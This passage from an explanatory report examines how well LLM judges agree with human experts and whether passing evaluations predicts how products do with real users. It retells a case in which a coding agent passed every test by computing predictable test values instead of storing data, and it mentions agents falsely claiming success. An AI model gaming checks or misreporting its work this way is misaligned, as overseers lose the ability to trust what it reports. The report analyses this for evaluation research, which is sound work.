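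Those checks also let the shop keep estimating its failure rate. Suppose staff read the riskiest 500 of 10,000 replies and find 60 failures, then read a random 500 of the other 9,500 and find three. Each reply in the random group represents 19 of the 9,500, so the estimated total is 60 + (3 × 19) = 117 failures, or about 1.2%. The estimate is rough because the random group had only three failures, but without that group the shop would know only that 12% of its riskiest replies failed.

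## Judge accuracy on professional and agent tasks

Much professional work can't be checked against a fixed answer, the way a refund period can be checked against a shop's policy. Two physicians can read the same medical advice and disagree about whether it is good enough, and an expert may need an hour to decide which of two business reports is better. Several research teams have compared model judges with qualified people on work like this, and found agreement ranging from about 93% to little better than guessing.

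### Medical answers

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how models respond in medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a newer Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets them.

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and usually two physicians judged each pair. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

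An F1 score combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria an answer fails and one for finding those it meets. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 is now old, but *MeditronFO* (2026) found much the same result with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, on the same cases. Gemma scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

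Matching the physicians is not a very high standard here, because any two of them disagreed about 22% of the time. They marked most criteria as met, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which makes their kappa only about 0.38. Most of their agreement was also on criteria they marked as met. At these rates, when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second would have agreed only about half the time. A company trying to catch bad medical advice would therefore have trouble establishing which answers its judge should flag.

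Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Test designers can add missing context, but this may not help much, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

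### Similar agreement, different scores

GPT-4.1 and Gemma agree with physicians about equally well, but they can give the same model different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus, a part that uses criteria shared by many conversations. Some of these differences may come from how each team ran the model, but a company comparing two medical assistants should use the same grader for both.

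The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 shared criteria, so they don't show how well either grader applies the many thousands of others, most of which are specific to a single conversation. Gemma's scores were lower than GPT-4.1's on the shared criteria and higher on the full benchmark, so good agreement on the shared ones may not carry over to the rest.

Newer medical benchmarks have changed both the cases and the graders. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions to a model. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides about the benchmark, says at least three physicians reviewed every example. Physician review should improve the cases and rubrics, but it doesn't test whether the grader applies a rubric as a physician would. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark also adjusts its scores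 for answer length because length can influence automated grading.

*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and it pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a small judge that physicians supervised. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, so grading errors matter most near that cutoff. One wrong verdict there could remove all of an answer's credit, but it would hardly affect the score of an answer that met 25.

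### Office work and research papers

*GDPval* (2025), another OpenAI benchmark, tests models on tasks from a range of occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

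A gap of five points sounds small, but the difference in accuracy may be larger. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability p, and all mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time would be wrong in about 25% of comparisons, compared with about 18% for an expert. Some comparisons probably have no right answer, in which case these figures are only a rough guide.

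OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests how well agents can reproduce the results of AI research papers. Its rubrics break each paper into many small requirements, and a judge passes or fails each one. To test the judges, the researchers hand-graded attempts to replicate five papers. Against these grades, the most cost-effective judge, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, and it cost $66 per paper.

o3-mini's score is higher than the HealthBench figures, but the two come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable. A requirement such as implementing a particular training step is also more concrete than many questions about medical advice. o3-mini is a dated model, and five papers are a small sample of AI research, however many requirements each one contains, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current judge would grade a different kind of paper.

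### Requests to help with research misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged whether a response refused or complied. Three people then labelled 997 of the responses using the same rubric.

GPT-5.5 matched the majority of the three people on 90.8% of responses, and Opus matched them on 91.5%. Opus's figure excludes the 24 responses for which the model gave no valid verdict. Counting these as errors would lower the figure to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's. Any two of the people agreed about 92% of the time, so overall the judges did almost as well as people.

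The overall figure combines types of request with very different results. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote each misconduct request in four ways, from the most overt to the most covert, and added a harmless version. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 matched the majority verdict and how often all three people agreed.

| Request | GPT-5.5 matches majority | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 79.5% |
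| Overt | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% |

On the covert requests, GPT-5.5 probably did worse than a person would. It matched the majority of the three people in 77.7% of cases, and all three people agreed in 77.2%, but unanimity is harder to reach than a match with the majority. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so two people agreed on average in about 85% of the covert cases (77.2 + 22.8 ÷ 3).

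Using both judges would not have helped much. They gave the same verdict on 92.4% of all the covert cases they judged, and when one disagreed with people, the other usually did too.

Judges did worst on covert requests but very well on the most covert ones, probably because responses to the most covert ones were easier to judge. In one scenario, a training run has stopped five rounds early. The covert version asks how to write up the result so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the story. A response can mix honest and dubious advice, and people may disagree about whether that counts as helping. The most covert version asks for the missing final row of the table, so a judge only has to check whether the response supplies invented numbers.

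The overt requests also fit this explanation. Agreement was higher on the overt versions, which ask the model to do something, than on the most overt versions, which often ask whether it is acceptable. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy depends more on how clear-cut the response is than on how well the user hides the misconduct.

### When the judge has the answer

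*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models remember what happened during an agent's work. Each question is about a trace of that work, and the traces average about 57,500 tokens. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is given only the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no.

At least two people labelled each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, and a third settled disagreements where necessary.

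| | People: wrong | People: right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 88 | 15 |
| Judge: right | 7 | 190 |

The judge gave the correct verdict on 92.67% of the answers. It caught 88 of the 95 wrong answers (93% sensitivity) and passed 190 of the 205 right ones (93% specificity).

This is a strong result for a small model that is no longer new. Qwen3-32B didn't need to read the trace as a judge, but it did much worse when it had to answer the questions from the trace, getting only 52% right. This is partly because it can read only about 32,000 tokens, so the researchers had to cut the middle out of long traces.

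A judge with a reference answer has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. It may recognise that "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are different answers even if it can't solve the problem itself. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the answer, compare it with the one it is grading and avoid being persuaded by a plausible mistake.

But a reference answer doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. If only 1% of answers were wrong, only about 11% of the answers the AMA-Bench judge rejected would actually be wrong, because it would still reject 7% of the right ones. Deciding whether an answer matches its reference can also be difficult. In the LongDS-Bench audit, people rejected about 10% of the data-analysis answers that a judge with the reference had passed.

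### Finding an error without help

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find errors without being given the right answer. They collected long solutions in medicine, science, maths, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Experts marked each solution, or each sentence, as correct or flawed and described the flaws.

The models had to decide whether a solution was flawed and identify the error that the expert had found. A Claude model checked whether each model's description of the error matched the expert's. The table shows how often the best model identified the error, with a comparison for each type of material.

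| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Surgical arguments, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85%, majority of three clinicians |
| Advanced science solutions | 69% | 79%, o3 with the correct solution |
| University-level maths and science solutions | 87% | 91%, o3 with the correct solution |
| Arguments about whether code works | 77% | 60%, human programmers |
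| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for wrong reasons | 40% | 26%, human programmers |

The science and maths rows include a comparison in which the model o3 saw the correct solution next to the flawed one and had to find the first error. It scored about nine points higher than the best unaided result in science and three points higher in maths, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. Even with the correct solution, o3 sometimes named a different error from the expert's, partly because people can disagree about where an argument first goes wrong.

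The clinician's 34% comes from exam questions that the researchers mostly chose because GPT-4 got them wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Most had trained in the UK, but the exam is American. The questions are also public, so the answers may have been in some models' training data. The result shows that the errors were hard to find, but it doesn't show that a judge model is better than clinicians at checking ordinary medical advice.

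All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Some models could tell that a solution was flawed but couldn't say why, and this finding may last longer than the scores. For example, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting flawed science solutions, but worse at identifying the error. A team that reads only the PASS or FAIL wouldn't notice this, and one that relies on the explanation might fix the wrong thing.

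Both models and people also did badly when an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. These arguments had no wrong conclusion to alert the judge to an earlier mistake.

To check whether a source supports a claim, a judge has to find the relevant passage or establish that there isn't one. The small judges that Cong and colleagues studied had difficulty judging factual consistency far more often than people did. Without a source, the task can be nearly impossible. When Li and colleagues tested three judges on general answers without a reference, the judges were right about hallucinations only slightly more often than chance.

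### Judging research proposals

*SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether research proposals were sound. Experts labelled 327 proposals, which also had labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 91.2% of the proposals the experts considered sound but caught only 35.2% of the unsound ones. When scored against the conference labels, they caught about the same share of unsound proposals, so the leniency doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. Jain and colleagues found similar leniency in models judging feedback on students' code.

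A stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals that the models caught to 85.0%, but macro F1 rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. Macro F1 would have risen much further if the models had kept passing nine in ten sound proposals, so they must have rejected many more sound ones. The stricter prompt mostly made the models more willing to reject proposals, and they remained poor at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

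Choosing between two proposals is also hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs for which the researchers described their judgments as strongly confident.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Its result is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing but clearly below the human estimate. Selecting pairs with confident labels probably also made the task easier, since close calls were more likely to be excluded.

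A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable had a fair chance in *TASTE*. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used little text to reason and had no web search. More time might improve the judgments of both. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and researchers could be wrong about which project would produce better results. Checking this would take years of completed projects.

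### Agent runs

A judge can evaluate an agent's work by reading the trace of what the agent did, and code can check the final state of the files or records it changed. Each method has its own typical errors.

| Method | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the trace | An agent that confidently reports a refund it never issued | An agent that takes an unusual but valid route |
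| Code checks the final state | An agent that issues the right refund without verifying the customer's identity | An agent that reaches a good result that the test's designer didn't expect |

Models that judge agent traces both miss problems and raise false alarms. Advani's judges could barely tell false claims of success from true ones. The judges that Dev and colleagues tested missed some planted violations and flagged some good transcripts.

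Final-state checks are more consistent, but people often disagree with them too, as the participants who played customers in *τ-bench* did.

A strict scoring rule can also produce a finding that weakens when people check the agents' tool calls. *DelegationBench* (2026) studies when agents should ask before acting. It used such a rule to decide whether an agent's tool call was equivalent to the intended one, and found a strong negative correlation (−0.758) between how often models reproduced the intended call and how often they acted without asking. Two reviewers then examined 200 calls. Correcting the results with their labels weakened the correlation to −0.212 or −0.394, depending on the reviewer, and fewer than half of the pairs of models kept their order. The sample had only 14 to 18 calls per model, so the corrected figures are too uncertain to rank the models.

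The two reviewers had trouble agreeing on whether a call counts as an error when it differs from the intended one but is safer. They gave the same verdict on correctness for 95.5% of the calls, but their kappa was only 0.173. One reviewer marked eight calls as incorrect and the other marked none. Both considered all six of the narrower operations safer than the intended ones but not equivalent to them, so a check that requires an exact match would fail an agent for choosing them.

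Combining the two methods avoids some of these mistakes. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, which gives agents 100 tasks in a simulated medical records system. Code checks whether the records end up in the right state, and graders with rubrics assess the reasoning and the written notes. The benchmark has 670 checks in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checks.

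This rule makes it hard for a bad run to pass, but it increases false alarms. With seven checks per task, if each independently rejected 5% of good work, about 30% of perfect runs would fail (1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 0.30). Code checks should make fewer random errors than this, so it makes sense to use a judge only for what code can't check.

### What predicts a judge's accuracy

Judges tend to do better where people agree, but the gap between judges and people also varies.

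| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse to help with misconduct? | 91% | 92% |
| The same question, covert requests only | 78% | about 85% |
| Does the medical answer meet this criterion? | 0.70 (macro F1) | 0.67 (macro F1) |
| Which piece of office work is better? | 66% | 71% |
| Which research proposal is better? | 60% | 77% |

Judges came closest to people, or slightly exceeded them, when the question was specific, and fell further behind when they had to choose the better piece of work overall. A specific question leaves less for the judge to decide, because the person who wrote the rubric has already decided what matters. This may also explain why two physicians can apply a criterion inconsistently while a model applies it about as well as either of them.

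For the shop, this suggests that a judge will be better at deciding whether a reply states the refund period than at choosing the reply a good manager would have written. For the second task, the shop could ask the judge several narrower questions, such as whether the reply answers the customer's question and says what to do next. It would still have to check that those questions capture what the manager cares about.

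Judge accuracy also depends on the type of failure. A wrong answer is easier to detect than a bad argument for a right one, and an agent's recorded action is easier to verify than advice that is partly good. People also have trouble with the harder cases, so a team's human labels may be least reliable where it most needs to test the judge.

These features often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing studies. *AMA-Bench* had a reference answer, short replies and a specific question, while *TASTE* had none of these. The evidence is stronger for reference answers than for the other features because some experiments, such as the one in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested the effect of removing the reference.

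## Whether passing an evaluation predicts performance in use

A language model judge can agree with human labellers on nearly every reply in a test set and still be a poor guide to how a product will do with customers. The labels may not measure what matters to customers, or the test set may be too unlike real use.

*GAUGE* (2026) gives a clear example of human ratings that measure the wrong thing. Three people rated how satisfying an agent's service was in 150 simulated customer conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.846 with their ratings, which is excellent by the usual standard and about as high as people's correlation with one another (0.85). However, the ratings for satisfaction, clarity, respect and helpfulness all had almost no relation to whether the agent had completed the task. When the judges checked conversations against the company's policy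 instead, their verdicts were much more closely related to task success.

### A database that passed its tests without storing data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a story told by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing data. The values in the test followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when the test requested it.

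Stoica is one of the researchers behind the paper that analyses this case. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, separate two causes:

- **The requirement gap** is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention.
- **The model gap** is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and the conditions in real use. Real users store values that no program can predict. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model.)

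Unpredictable test values would have exposed this shortcut, but they wouldn't necessarily fix the other gap. A database that loses all its data in a crash could still pass if nobody had required it to survive one.

The online shop has both problems. Its managers may not realize that they want a person to approve large refunds until the assistant issues one for several thousand dollars. This is a requirement gap, and even a judge that applied the written rubric perfectly would have passed the refund. The shop also has a model gap, because its simulated customers volunteer details that real customers leave out.

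Memory can also make a model behave differently in use than in evaluation. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) found that a model could answer the same question very differently in a fresh session than in a logged-in user's session, where it can draw on the user's history. According to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, the US standards agency NIST warns that measurements from controlled settings may not carry over to deployment, because users, prompts and operating conditions change what the system does.

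Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally prove that either gap is closed while the world keeps changing. Even a formal proof shows only that a program meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions. Extra reviewers, human or machine, don't help much if they all read the same incomplete requirements. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and relies on human approval and evidence from the running software to address both gaps.

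A team can get some of that evidence before a full launch. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers copies of real requests, but customers never see its replies, so the team can't learn how they would react. To find that out, the team can use a canary release, which gives the new version to a small group of customers.

### VentureBeat's three surveys

The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies how often this goes wrong. It ran a survey in each of three months in 2026:

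| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Released something that passed evaluation, then failed a customer | 50% of all respondents | 49% of all respondents | 61% of those that evaluate before release |
| Allow production changes without human review, or are building towards it | 66% of all respondents | 75% of those deploying agents | 56% of those deploying agents |

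In the June results, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half the respondents had released an agent or feature in the previous year that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure customers could see. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that evaluations matched real outcomes poorly.

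Another 36% of respondents reported no such failure, 8% ran no evaluations before release and 6% didn't track causes well enough to know. Some of the 36% may have missed failures, since VentureBeat found that only 23% of respondents automatically checked whether live answers were right. About half monitored only whether the system was running.

In July, full trust rose to 13% and complaints about poor alignment with real outcomes fell to 19%, while failures stayed at 49%, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). The number of people reporting full trust rose from about 8 in June to about 14 in July. A summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* adds that trust grew mainly among companies that hadn't yet had such a failure. Companies that had were less trusting but were moving faster to remove human review. The failures may not have caused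 this, because a company that releases many agents has more chances to fail and more reason to automate its releases.

The August figures come from Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The 61% excludes companies that run no evaluations, so it isn't directly comparable with June's 50%. Excluding those companies from the June figure as well gives about 54%, and a seven-point difference between samples this small could easily be chance.

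The share of companies allowing or building towards unreviewed changes fell from 75% to 56%, a drop too large to dismiss as ordinary sampling error. The August sample had more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. But each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, soon after OpenAI had announced that it was winding down its Evals product. That jump suggests that the two groups of respondents were different, which may also explain part of the fall in unreviewed changes.

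The surveys also didn't count launches that went well or bad releases that evaluations stopped, so they show that a release can pass evaluation and still fail, but not how well passing predicts performance in use. If each release that passes has a 3% chance of causing a visible failure, a company with 23 releases a year has about an even chance of at least one (1 − 0.97^23 ≈ 0.50). The 50% figure is therefore compatible with evaluations that are right about 97% of the releases they pass, and also with much less accurate evaluations at companies that release less often.

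### Whether a better score means a better outcome

To find out how well passing an evaluation predicts performance in use, a company needs records of many past changes, including how each one affected the evaluation score and customers. Companies usually measure the effect on customers with an A/B test, which randomly gives some customers the new version and others the old one and compares the results.

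Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why agreement with human labels can't replace these records. Agreement is measured on individual outputs, but a company deciding on a release needs to know whether changes that raise the score also tend to improve the outcome. Similarly, in medicine, patients with a better blood test result may live longer, but a drug that improves the result doesn't necessarily extend life.

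Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes releasing a change without an A/B test only if:

P(effect on customers ≤ 0, given the change in score) ≤ α

α is the risk the company accepts, such as 10%. If the score falls so far that the chance of an improvement is no more than α, the company drops the change. It runs an A/B test on changes with scores in between.

In Schultzberg's invented example, a support agent has a log of 200 past changes, and the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the share of problems resolved. The parameters imply this prediction, in percentage points:

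expected gain in problems resolved = 0.05 + 0.093 × (gain in score − 0.5)

Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. A one-point gain in score predicts an improvement of 0.1 points, but there is still a 33% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse. That risk falls to 10% only when the score rises by 2.94 points. With 10% as the threshold, the company could release 14% of its changes and drop 6% based on the score alone. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though the score is a fairly good predictor.

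The relationship is also hard to estimate because the measurements of both effects are noisy. In the example, a true figure of 60% would show up as only 24% in the company's records, and a team that didn't correct for noise might abandon a useful evaluation. Mixing different kinds of change can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose small prompt edits barely affect the score or customer outcomes, while new models improve both. Combining the two kinds of change will show a strong relationship, even if the score can't be used to distinguish good prompt edits from bad ones. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the score explains none of the variation within either of two groups but 81% of it when the groups are combined.

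A judge that treats the two versions differently can reverse the result. These figures come from another of Schultzberg's examples:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are acceptable | 63% | 65% |
| Acceptable replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Failures that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's overall pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is two points better, but the judge marks its good replies slightly more harshly, perhaps because of their style, and so scores it a quarter of a point lower than the old one. More test cases would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Labelling replies from both versions would reveal it.

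### Comparisons with live outcomes

Few published studies compare judges' scores with what happened to real users, and they disagree.

The most encouraging result is in *A/B Agent* (2026), which describes a system that proposes strategies for a company to try in A/B tests. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored the strategies, and the paper compares its scores with the online results. The overall score had a correlation of 0.668 with the outcome and an AUROC of 0.870 for separating strategies with positive effects from those with negative ones. A score for correctness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.742 and an AUROC of 0.882.

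These are good results, and they came from a different judge than the one the system had used to refine its strategies. But a correlation of 0.668 means the score explains about 45% of the variation in outcomes, less than in Schultzberg's example, where four out of five changes still needed an A/B test. Rating business strategies, as this judge did, is also a different task from checking replies to customers.

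Language model judges have done worse at predicting which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) notes that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of cases where the new design won. A judge that always prefers the changed page can therefore be right 75% to 85% of the time without knowing anything about design. Always choosing the changed page doesn't raise AUROC, which counts in favour of *A/B Agent*. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance, then spent six weeks testing judges against real outcomes. Most of the results were negative, and the one setting that looked useful was inconclusive on new data.

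Schultzberg's test used headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini, a dated model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, the ratings explained 2.3% of the variation in clicks after correction for noise. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale before the headline was safe to publish without a test. This is a poor test of judges in general because people click for reasons other than clarity, a mismatch Schultzberg chose knowingly. But it shows that a precisely measured score can be almost irrelevant to the outcome.

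*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. One offline benchmark replays recorded editing sessions. A suggestion that matches one people have labelled gets that label's score, and an LLM judge scores the rest. The team then ran A/B experiments with real users and compared offline scores with online results across versions of the model. The uncertainty was wide, and one relationship was positive in one phase of the project and negative in the other, so the team couldn't establish which offline measure best predicts online success.

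One of the clearest improvements came when the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored. The number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22.4%. Users with and without this change had the same model, so a benchmark that scores only the model's suggestions would have shown no difference.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. A video streaming service used a judge to control the quality of short explanations for its recommendations. Over five weeks, it compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none, in a test covering tens of millions of people. Explanations raised viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2%, and sessions in which someone found something to play by 0.3%. The researchers call a good match between judge and people necessary but not sufficient for such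 a benefit. The experiment can't show that it is necessary, because no group saw explanations that the judge would have rejected. The results show that explanations help a little, but not whether higher-scoring ones help more.

Judges have also done badly at predicting what individual users like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied an assistant that writes personalised research reports. Four judges received the same background as the user, including the user's papers, and six labelled examples, and had to predict whether the user had liked each output. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did better than guessing this way.

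A judge can even prefer the version that helps users less. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model revised using a user's feedback with answers it revised alone. Feedback led to 9% to 32% more resolved cases, yet judges often chose the version without it. They tended to misjudge the same cases that the model couldn't fix by itself. The user had supplied information that neither model had, such as that the link in the reply was broken. A team that relied on the judge to choose between versions could discard improvements its customers had asked for.

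Comparisons with expert review of randomly chosen live traffic seem to be even rarer. Complaints are easier to collect, but customers rarely complain about mistakes in their favour.

### How a good score goes stale

An evaluation that once predicted outcomes well can stop doing so while its scores stay the same.

A test result can become outdated when customers change. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 97% of simple questions and 70% of complicated ones correctly. If 10% of questions are complicated, both in the test set and in real traffic, its failure rate is 5.7%. The shop then starts selling abroad, and questions about customs and foreign returns raise the complicated share of real traffic to 40%. The real failure rate rises to 13.8%, while the old test set still gives 5.7%. Live monitoring would reveal the increase if the judge could recognise failures in the new questions, but nobody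 has checked whether it can. Software, suppliers and policies also change, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing down the important assumptions behind a test and monitoring whether they still hold.

The judge may change too. MagicSchool's pass rate collapsed after a vendor's upgrade, which was hard to miss, but a smaller change is easier to misread. If an upgrade makes the judge more lenient and the pass rate rises two points, the team may credit its latest prompt. The team could separate the two explanations by having the old and new judges grade the same stored replies, but only if the old judge is still available. The people who supply the labels can also change their standards.

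Using the evaluation as a release gate makes this kind of decay harder to see. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it stops learning how those changes affect customers. It still tests changes with middling scores, but their results could look normal even after high scores had stopped predicting how changes affect customers. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of the changes that the gate would have released.

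Teams also wear out an evaluation by using it to choose what to build. Any score is partly true quality and partly the judge's error, so picking the highest score favours versions that the judge overrates. If quality and error are unrelated and roughly follow a bell curve, the real part of a winner's lead is:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Vq ÷ (Vq + Ve)

where Vq is the variance in quality between versions and Ve is the variance in the judge's errors. Suppose the two are equal, each with a standard deviation of one point. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the best can expect it to score about 2.6 points above average and to be about 1.3 points better. With 100 prompts, the winner scores about 3.5 points above average and is about 1.8 points better.

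In this example, trying more prompts still helps, but the score increasingly overstates the benefit. Selection can make the product worse when the evaluator greatly overrates a few options. The fast database was one of these, because it scored well by no longer doing what it was supposed to do. Krentsel and colleagues point out that agents can try far more versions than a human developer and learn from each result what the evaluator rewards, so they are more likely to find such an option.

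Krentsel and colleagues advise keeping some test cases out of development, as does Lorica. These cases expose a version of a system that does well only on the questions it was tuned on. They help less with the judge's biases, because a judge that overrates apologetic replies will also overrate them on new questions. The Copilot team used a general-purpose language model both to reward its model in training and to score suggestions in its benchmarks, so a higher benchmark score could partly mean that the model had learned to produce what such a grader rates highly. The team's A/B experiments didn't depend on that grader, because they measured what programmers did with the suggestions.

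## Validation protocols and vendors' own accuracy evidence

A company choosing a judge has to decide how much testing is enough. Norman and colleagues offer a checklist based on their results with 21 judges, which they call the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
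2. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and report its position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at a temperature of zero, with stored responses turned off, and report how often it repeats itself.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one that records people's preferences and one with correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

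Some of these steps would have prevented bad choices in the study they come from. Step 4 flags Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted people's preferences well but often picked wrong answers. Step 5 flags Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave very steady verdicts but were influenced too much by the order of the answers.

### What the five steps would miss

The protocol sets pass marks only in step 5, and a weak judge can meet them. GPT-4o-mini passes, with a repeatability of 0.959 and a position bias of 0.047. But on JudgeBench its kappa is only 0.325, and swapping the order of the answers changes 38% of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured position bias only on MT-Bench, where swapping changed 12.7% of verdicts. A team following the protocol would see the low kappa in its report, but the protocol doesn't set a minimum kappa.

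Position bias is also an average, so changes in opposite directions offset each other, as they did with MiniMax M2.7. Norman and colleagues also measured the share of verdicts that changed, but the protocol doesn't require this measurement.

The online shop would have a more basic problem, because it could complete the whole protocol without labelling any of its own replies. Its refund judge grades one reply at a time, so there is no order to swap, and steps 2 and 5 don't apply. Step 4 uses existing benchmarks.

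| Error | Why the protocol would miss it |
|---|---|
| The judge misses most wrong refund promises | No step requires labels from the shop's own traffic |
| A vendor's upgrade makes the judge stricter | No step requires a later retest |
| A change of layout or rubric wording flips the verdict | Only the order of the answers changes |
| The judge is harsher on the new assistant than the old one | Kappa combines all the outputs |
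| The judge is 99% confident in wrong verdicts | No step compares confidence with accuracy |

The RAND harness described earlier covers some of the third row. Norman and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They ran every test within five weeks, in English, with one prompt template. They didn't measure confidence because most providers in the study don't release the necessary probabilities.

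They also warn that a team could adopt one step, such as reporting kappa, and wrongly believe it had dealt with reliability, or could abandon a useful judge because its kappa is much lower than its raw agreement. The protocol is a sensible way to compare general-purpose judges before trying one, but passing it is weak evidence that a judge works on a particular product.

### One benchmark or all similar questions

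The protocol doesn't require a margin of error either. Norman and colleagues report single values and treat them as exact results for each full benchmark. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6%, a difference of about three pairs in 350. The order could easily reverse on another 350 pairs of the same kind.

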